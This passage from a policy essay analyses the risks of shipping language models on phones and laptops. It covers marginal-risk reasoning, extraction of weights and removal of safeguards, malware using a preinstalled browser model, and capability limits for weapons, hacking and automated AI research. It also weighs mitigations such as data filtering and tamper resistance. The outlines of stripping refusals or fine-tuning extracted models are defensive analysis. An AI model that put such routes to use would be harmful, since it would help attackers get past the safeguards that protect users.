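For today's phone models, this objection is weak when applied to the most serious dangers, because downloadable models of the same size are probably far below any such limit. It is stronger for fraud and harassment, because the existing harm is large and no developer's framework sets a threshold for them.

### Small steps add up

Marginal risk is measured from a baseline that moves. Each new release becomes part of what people already have, and the next developer starts from there. If ten releases each raise the risk by 3% over the one before, the total rises by about a third:

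1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34

Suppose a company plans ten releases, each raising the risk by 3% over the one before, and allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 5%. All ten pass if the company compares each release with the previous one. If it compares them all with the original baseline, the second already fails, because the risk is then about 6% above that baseline.

Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own method. They advised developers to weigh absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level through small increases. Gpt-oss's small lead over DeepSeek in biology is an example of such an increase.

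Recent steps between phone models have been much larger than 3%, at least in ability. Artificial Analysis scored the earlier Gemma 3n E2B at 5 and Gemma 4 E2B at 15. The E4B versions went from 6 to 19. These scores don't measure risk, and tripling a score on an easy scale may add no danger. But if a company compared each new phone model only with the latest downloadable ones, its models could go from harmless to worrying in a few generations without the company ever finding a significant marginal risk.

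Better defences can offset a small increase in harm from each release, but defenders need time to build them. If improved filters and software patches cut the harm by 3% between releases, they almost exactly cancel a 3% increase (1.03 × 0.97 ≈ 0.999). AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Ten small releases within a year could come too fast for hospital IT staff to keep up, even if the same ten spread over ten years might do no harm.

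A fixed baseline deals with most of the problem, and the safe reference models in the EU's Code of Practice partly provide one. Tse and colleagues propose a lighter remedy in which developers periodically review whether growing capabilities have changed the right threshold for release. For a product like Chrome, which replaces its model without asking the user, the baseline should be a version from a fixed date, and the company should keep testing new versions against it.

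### A model that is already installed

The second premise is weakest for models that arrive preinstalled. Millions of people who would never visit Hugging Face now have a language model on their computers. A few of them may use it to harass an ex-partner or write a fake letter from a bank.

People who have a model only because it came with their device probably add less risk than it might seem. If they use it through the product, they have to deal with its refusals and filters. To get rid of those, they have to copy the file out and run it elsewhere, and anyone who can do that can also download a similar model such as Gemma. So preinstallation matters mostly when the harmful task looks innocent, as many scam emails do. Even then, free hosted chatbots write better emails, although their providers may notice a pattern of abuse.

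Someone other than the device's owner could also misuse the model. Intruders who break into a computer often use legitimate programs they find there, which security experts call "living off the land." Oesch and Hutchins warned in *Living Off the LLM* (2025) that language models on the device would become one of those programs. In *Living off the Local Model* (November 2026), Fleshman and Lucas found that malicious software could use Chrome's built-in model, though the model's frequent errors were the main limit. More installations mean more exposed computers, and no provider can cut off access the way it can with a hosted model.

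Downloadable models are a poor baseline for this threat, which depends on a model already being on somebody else's machine. Gemma's availability on Hugging Face doesn't put it there. A shipped model could add some risk even if it were worse than every free alternative. Making it better at reading and summarizing for ordinary users would also make it more useful to an intruder.

It is hard to say how much risk a model already on the device adds, because an intruder who has got into a computer can do plenty of damage without one, and nobody has measured how much more they do with one. Fleshman and Lucas point out that organisations can turn Chrome's model off centrally, though they lose the features that need it. They also suggest that browsers tell users when the model is running, as they do for the camera. These measures reduce the risk without taking the model away from everyone, and they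 address the problem more directly than any test of how dangerous the weights would be in the wrong hands.

### What test scores leave out

Models with the same general score can respond very differently to dangerous requests. In Thinking Machines' comparison, Inkling-Small and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash both score 40 on a general index, but on a test of how safely models respond to dangerous prompts, Inkling-Small scores 71.6% and DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 32.0%.

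The nonprofit SaferAI found a similar split between capability and risk near the frontier, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading hosted models at hacking and biology tasks, but it refused none of the risky tasks SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the hosted models, refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test.

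How much this matters depends on who is misusing the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run models unmodified, from skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources like a model developer's. Refusals stop some ordinary users but hardly slow the other three groups. A professional team can also strip a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Once weights are outside the product, comparing models by raw capability is therefore fairer, and good refusals should count for little in a shipped model's favor.

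A phone model with weak filters can still add risk inside the product even if stronger models are free to download, because most people will only ever use the model there. It may also have access to the user's messages and apps, which a model file from Hugging Face lacks on its own.

### Where the argument holds, and who relies on it

The argument is strongest against a device owner who copies the weights out, and its strength varies by product:

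| Shipped model | Closest downloadable match | Does the argument work for extracted weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano 4 Full | Gemma 4 E4B, its parent | Yes, unless Google's unexplained changes added a harmful skill |
| Aion 1.0 Instruct | Its own weights, if Microsoft published them as planned | Yes, from the date of publication |
| Aion 1.0 Plan | Gemma 4 at 12 or 31 billion parameters | Plausible but untested, especially for long computer tasks |
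| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Perhaps the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 | Unknown, since Apple's evaluations don't include a comparison |

The argument that a release adds little risk when similar models can already be downloaded would fail for a phone model that was unusually good at one dangerous task. Developers often specialize small models, and a 4-billion-parameter model trained to find software flaws might do so better than much larger general models. Average scores would not show the difference. The argument would also fail for the first model of its kind to fit on ordinary laptops, since larger downloadable models don't help people who can't run them.

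Google's Nano 4 has low marginal risk because Google had already published Gemma 4. Whether Google took an acceptable risk therefore depends mostly on what Gemma 4 added to the models available in spring 2026. It seems to have added little in general ability, at least among the larger models, since Qwen scored slightly higher.

Several developers openly use the marginal-risk argument. It was central to Thinking Machines' decision on Inkling and contributed to OpenAI's on gpt-oss, and the safety frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each allow some version of it. Tse and colleagues also apply it in their recommendations, which call for the heaviest testing of releases that surpass the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. Nearly every phone model would fall into the lightest group.

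*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an August 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that governments should allow powerful open models by default, partly because there was little evidence that they had raised catastrophic risk above the baseline. Evidence was indeed lacking, but that is weak support for a default, because a risk that few people have measured could be small or large. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open-weight models as unclear, and Tse and colleagues say most evaluations don't systematically compare models with a baseline.

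Companies that ship models on devices could fill part of that gap by publishing comparisons of those models with downloadable ones on dangerous tasks. For phone-sized models, the results would probably favour the companies.

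## Which capability levels should rule out local deployment

Shipping a model on devices may add little risk if an equally good model is already on Hugging Face, but the shipped model can still be dangerous. Developers also need to decide what level of capability should rule out putting a model on people's devices.

### Judging the model without its safeguards

The risk from a hosted model depends on what it can do and how well its safeguards work. With a shipped model, someone may get rid of the safeguards. Let *q* be the chance that somebody extracts the weights, strips the safeguards and shares the result. Then:

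expected harm from shipping = (1 − *q*) × harm with safeguards + *q* × harm without them

Suppose safeguards cut a model's expected harm from 1,000 units to 1 when they work, and *q* is the chance that they fail. If *q* is 1%, the expected harm from shipping is about 11 units, nearly all of it from cases where the safeguards fail. For an unencrypted file like Chrome's, *q* is close to 1 and the expected harm is close to 1,000. In this example, *q* would have to be well below one in a thousand before the company could give the safeguards much credit. Researchers recovered most of the models they tried to extract from encrypted apps, which is evidence of a far higher *q*.

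A company should judge a shipped model on its unmitigated capability, meaning what it can do after someone has removed its refusals and filters, trained it further for a harmful task, and connected it to tools such as web search. If that capability would cause unacceptable harm, the company shouldn't ship the model, however well it behaves inside the product.

Google defines its critical capability levels as the points where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures." A hosted model can reach one of these levels and still be acceptable, because Google can add monitoring and filters. A model shipped on devices would lose most of these safeguards once someone extracted a copy. A model that reaches one of these levels should therefore not be deployed locally, even with added safeguards.

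The limit for shipped models should be somewhat below the capability level, because they need a wider margin than hosted ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above what the developer advertised. For weapons, Google's lower, tracked level would be a sensible limit.

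### What a consumer device can protect

Google recommends Security Level 2+ for models that reach its weapons or cyberattack capability levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and the model file in Chrome didn't meet even that, since hobbyists posted copies of it in 2024. Level 2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target. Software encryption might meet level 1 but would struggle to meet level 2.

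The additions that turn level 2 into 2+, such as insider-risk teams, have no equivalent on a phone that belongs to the user. Protected hardware comes closer, but Wang and colleagues' design, for example, doesn't cover physical tampering by the phone's owner. It seems that no ordinary consumer device currently meets level 2+ when the attacker is its owner.

Google recommends security level 3 or 4 for models that greatly speed up AI research. Level 3 may include measures that stop any one person from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 may add isolated weights and stronger data-center security. Anyone who buys a laptop with the model on it has the kind of access that level 3 is meant to prevent.

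A company that shipped such a model anyway would have to meet Google's security condition by one of the other two routes, and both amount to deciding whether to publish the weights.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The case for a firm limit is clearest for capabilities that help people make weapons that attack the body, because a software patch can't protect a body as it can a browser. Google says a leak could be very damaging because defences against some of these weapons are difficult to build.

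OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability in biology and chemistry, and a phone maker couldn't keep most of those safeguards in place. Anthropic wants a strong argument that people with basic technical training won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would be hard to make about a model they could retrain at home. Under either company's rules, then, a model can be safe enough to host but too dangerous to ship on devices. For example, ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI treated as High in July 2025, belonged on a server.

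The capability limit could rise if other defences improved. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) recommends stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make a model's advice less useful to someone who can't buy the materials. Developers shouldn't count on such screening when setting the limit until it is reliable.

### Cyberattack

A model that finds software flaws also helps people fix them, so it is harder to decide what level of this capability should rule out local deployment. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but it doesn't recommend more than security level 2+. It expects automated defence and social adaptation to reduce the harm from a leak, and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much.

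That argument assumes defenders move quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an experiment with GLM 5.3, which anyone can download. The model turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working one-click exploits for six releases. Each cost roughly $1,000. The model worked fast enough that the exploits could be used against people who hadn't received the fixes.

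Slow hardware gives less protection than it seems to. In its tests of simulated network attacks, AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A top MacBook Pro running gpt-oss-120b writes about 50 tokens a second, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), so an attempt that used the full allowance would take about 23 days:

100,000,000 ÷ 50 = 2,000,000 seconds

This understates what an attacker could do, since models process input tokens faster than they generate output. More importantly, someone who has extracted the weights can move them to a rented server. A company therefore shouldn't treat a phone's slowness as a safeguard.

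OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity would also rule out shipping a model on devices, and its Critical threshold certainly would. Unlike the limit for biology, this one can be temporary, because releasing a model does much less harm once defenders have used similar models to find and fix the flaws it could exploit.

### Automated AI research

Google's first level for AI research describes a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. This test is awkward for a phone model because it depends on how people have already used the model. Google could ship a model that nobody had yet tried on AI research and find out only later that it met the level.

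At the second level, a model can do all the work of any team improving AI at Google, at about the same cost. Google worries that anyone with unrestricted access to such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach much more dangerous abilities. If a 4-billion-parameter model ever reached this level, its small size would make it more worrying. One phone can't do much research, but someone could extract the model and run thousands of copies cheaply in a data center.

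A model shipped on a device couldn't have the security controls OpenAI requires at its High threshold, and shipping it would be very hard to defend under Anthropic's general standard. This is probably the limit that phone models are furthest from reaching, and the one that leaves the least room for exceptions.

### How far small and open models trail the frontier

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

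The lag in hacking skill seems to be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at the upper end of AISI's 2026 range. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind the US in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

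These are mostly models for data centers. On consumer hardware, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models running on one gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. On the Artificial Analysis index, the score of the best open model that fits on the most expensive MacBook Pro rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the leading closed model, GPT-5.5, at 60. The laptop scores are also slightly too high, because Artificial Analysis tests full-precision models and laptops run compressed versions. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the usual loss from compression at one to three points.

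Phone models trail by much more. Tunguz, an investor, found that Gemma 4 E4B matched GPT-4o on a coding test 23 months after GPT-4o came out. One coding test is thin evidence, but the lag is similar on the GPQA science questions. E4B scored 58.6% in April 2026, 19 months after OpenAI's o1-mini became the first closed model in Epoch AI's table to beat that score. Google and Epoch AI may not have run the questions in the same way, so a difference of a point or two means little.

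Test scores probably make small models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* notes that closed labs also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the public frontier is slightly behind the real one.

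### A dated estimate

The lag gives a rough date for when a device could hold a model at a given limit:

date on the device ≈ date a closed model reached the limit + lag

The starting date for weapons is May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Anthropic flagged the model as carrying a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The starting date for cyberattack is September 2026, when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold.

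The estimate assumes a lag of 6 to 12 months for a gaming PC and 19 to 23 months for a phone. The latest date in each range uses twice the longer lag, in case benchmarks overstate the abilities of small models as much as they overstate those of open ones. The estimate also assumes that dangerous skills spread to small models as fast as general ability does, and that developers do nothing to stop them.

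| Device | Weapons limit (from May 2025) | Cyberattack limit (from September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC or powerful laptop | November 2025 to May 2027 | March 2027 to September 2028 |
| Phone | December 2026 to March 2029 | April 2028 to July 2030 |

The ranges are wide, and the early dates are probably too early. Small models are weakest at the long, many-step tasks that matter for serious attacks, as E4B's 8% score on the command-line jobs suggests. A model with a fifth or a tenth of the parameters can also store fewer facts about biology. However, the cyberattack column uses OpenAI's higher threshold, and a model at the lower one, High, would reach phones sooner.

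Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, arrives at a roughly similar date for ordinary laptops, starting from Anthropic's strongest 2026 models. He assumes that open models trail by about four months on benchmarks and take another six to 12 months to match real-world performance.

Powerful PCs are the more immediate problem. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 84.3% on the science questions, above the 80% for Opus 4 and 83% for OpenAI's o3 listed by Epoch AI. These scores don't show that the large Gemma can help someone make a weapon, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than guiding a person through laboratory work. But OpenAI used o3 as its example of a model safely below the High threshold, and people can now run a model with similar scores on a PC. Google could settle the matter by publishing a dangerous-capability test of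 a maliciously fine-tuned version.

Of the models built into products, Microsoft's Aion 1.0 Plan deserves the closest look. The Gemma model closest to it in size did well enough on the same questions that a company can no longer assume a model of that size is far below every capability limit.

### When a rival has already published an equal model

Suppose that in 2028 a company has an AI model for phones that is just above the limit on weapons capability, and a rival published the weights of an equally capable model last month. An absolute limit would forbid the company from shipping its model, while a marginal test would allow it because people who want such a model can already get one.

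Supporters of the marginal test are right that holding back the second model doesn't remove the first. Withholding models also deprives people of their benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who use a phone to diagnose cassava leaves without a signal, with a model that fits on the handset. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers adds that others besides model developers can defend against misuse. Banks can block fraudulent payments, and fertilizer sellers can control the ingredients of explosives. The commentary argues for restricting an open model only when there is reasonably strong evidence that the risk is unacceptable and that less burdensome measures can't deal with it.

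That standard is sensible, but part of the evidence behind it is out of date. In August 2025 the commentary said that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages." By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from attackers. He may be right in the long run, but it was premature to call the debate moot in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged the leading open model at the time, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Even a few months' lead can help defenders a lot.

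The main argument for an absolute limit is that a marginal test lets the least careful developer decide what others can release. Petropoulos and colleagues call OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models "a moving target." Within weeks of that release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic kept Opus 4 on its servers and flagged its weapons risk, while DeepSeek's updated R1, published the same month, beat it on combined benchmarks. Under a loose marginal test, Anthropic could have published Opus 4's weights that summer. The benchmarks didn't measure weapons risk, which is a good reason to apply the test strictly.

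CAISI puts the overall ability of GLM-5.2, an open model, level with that of GPT-5.2, which came out five months after OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. It also found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do. It would still be a mistake for a phone maker to use GLM-5.2 as its baseline and conclude that nearly anything is safe to ship, because GLM-5.2 doesn't run on a phone. A model that does would let people avoid renting a server from a company that might notice misuse.

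A fixed capability limit and a comparison with published models currently give the same result if the comparison includes only models that run on the same device. The first phone-sized model above the limit would fail both tests, because no published model of that size would match it. Once such a model is published, later models with similar capabilities would still fail the limit but could pass the comparison.

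A developer could then reasonably use the absolute limit as its default, with a narrow exception. The exception would apply only if the other model passed the full comparison for extracted weights, on the dangerous task and on the same hardware, and had been copied so widely that taking it down would achieve little. The developer would also have to explain its decision publicly, as OpenAI's rules already require. This exception seems acceptable for cyberattack, particularly after defenders have had time to prepare.

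Allowing local deployment whenever a comparable model is already on Hugging Face seems too lenient for biological weapons. Suppose a model ships on 100 million phones, and one owner in 10 million uses it to attempt something they would never have looked for a model on Hugging Face to do. That adds ten attempts, which would be negligible for fraud but not for biological attacks, even if most of them failed.

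### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues want developers to match a model's openness to how safe they can show it to be. Most models could stay open. If a frontier model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, just as only approved researchers can use certain medical databases. Others could work with it in a sandbox, where they can run the model without handling the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access.

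Consumer products fit only the lowest and highest tiers of this scheme. A company can't check the credentials of everyone who buys a phone, and a sandbox on the buyer's machine is only as secure as that machine. The middle tiers could work for a hospital server or for robots sold to known customers, which is roughly how Google has handled Gemini Robotics On-Device.

The proposal also leaves open where the thresholds should be. Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes develop them with weapons and security experts. This would be better than each company choosing its own, but it was only a plan in July 2025, and they noted that the institutes have different priorities. The AI Frontiers commentary otherwise argues for openness, but it would accept outside evaluations and a documented decision before a frontier release if necessary, so the two sides agree more on testing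 than on limits.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A developer whose model is near a capability limit can try to make it less dangerous instead of withholding it. The best-supported method is to remove hazardous text from the training data. The UK AI Security Institute, with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that this could be over ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training, without significantly reducing performance.

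Filtering the training data is also cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that one filtering method used less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. If training a typical phone model costs about $1 million, as estimated earlier, 1% is $10,000. The share would probably be larger for a small model, because the amount of text to filter doesn't shrink with the model. That method also threw out many harmless documents.

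Filtering has worked best on whole scientific fields. It works less well on narrow topics or on general tendencies, such as a willingness to be abusive. One version that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss had little effect. Hacking knowledge is even harder to remove, because a programmer's assistant needs much of it. If a small model is distilled from the answers of a larger one that knows about pathogens, the developer presumably has to filter those answers as well.

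A model can also look things up. In one experiment, a model with no knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. Phone assistants increasingly search the web, so the developer should test the filtered model with search turned on.

### Making the weights hard to retrain or copy

Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals or teaching it what it was meant not to know. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that researchers who propose these methods often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but that the best methods last for several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so tamper resistance mainly makes an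 attack slightly more expensive. The methods that hold longest also tend to damage the model's general knowledge. A developer could reasonably add tamper resistance to a filtered model, but shouldn't ship a model that depends on it.

Protected hardware is meant to lower *q*, the chance that the weights get out. Some researchers propose tying a model to certified chips so that it won't run elsewhere. The same review considers this useful only in niche cases, partly because it needs specialized secure hardware. Another proposal keeps the weights encrypted even while the model calculates, but current versions can handle only tens of millions of parameters. A 4-billion-parameter phone model is about 100 times too big, and Chrome's 197-million-parameter Gemma is also too big.

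Better hardware could eventually make *q* small, but it would not stop people from tricking the model inside the product. It is most useful when the developer expects the model to be harmless by the time someone breaks the protection.

### Shipping less of the model

A narrow model can do only one job, such as transcribing speech. The evidence that narrowness makes a model safe is mostly indirect, and safety depends heavily on how the developer made the model. A model trained from scratch on speech never learned chemistry. If the developer instead fine-tuned a general model to proofread, the weights probably still contain knowledge of chemistry, which someone could make usable again with more fine-tuning. Some narrow models are dangerous because of the job they do, as NTIA recognized with protein design tools.

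The developer can also keep the dangerous ability on a server. The model on the phone handles summaries and dictation, and difficult questions about biology or hacking go to a hosted model with monitoring. Apps built on Firebase AI Logic already switch between on-device and hosted models, though for convenience rather than safety. The device's owner can disable the software that routes questions, so this protects people only if the model on the phone can't answer the dangerous ones. Users also give up some privacy, and they can't reach the hosted model without a connection.

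Splitting a model between the phone and a server is less promising. The split is meant to make a stolen file useless without the missing layers. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and researchers don't know how much a developer would have to hide to stop them. The two parts must also exchange data for every token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, communication adds 20 seconds to a 400-token answer.

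### Waiting

The simplest option is to ship the model later. A company that waits before putting a model on a hundred million laptops extends the four to seven months that AISI measured for preparing against hacking, at least for the machines it supplies.

Delaying local deployment helps only if defenders use the time. Hospitals and small firms that take a year to install updates gain little from a five-month delay, and the Firefox experiment suggests that attackers can exploit a fix before users have it. Defenders also have less time if another developer publishes an equally capable model during the delay. A company should therefore tie its delay to something it can check, such as whether most users have installed the relevant fixes, rather than to a date.

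Delay helps much less against biological weapons, because five months is not long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine against a threat that nobody has identified. A company with a phone model above that limit would need to remove the ability and show that hostile fine-tuning and web search don't restore it.
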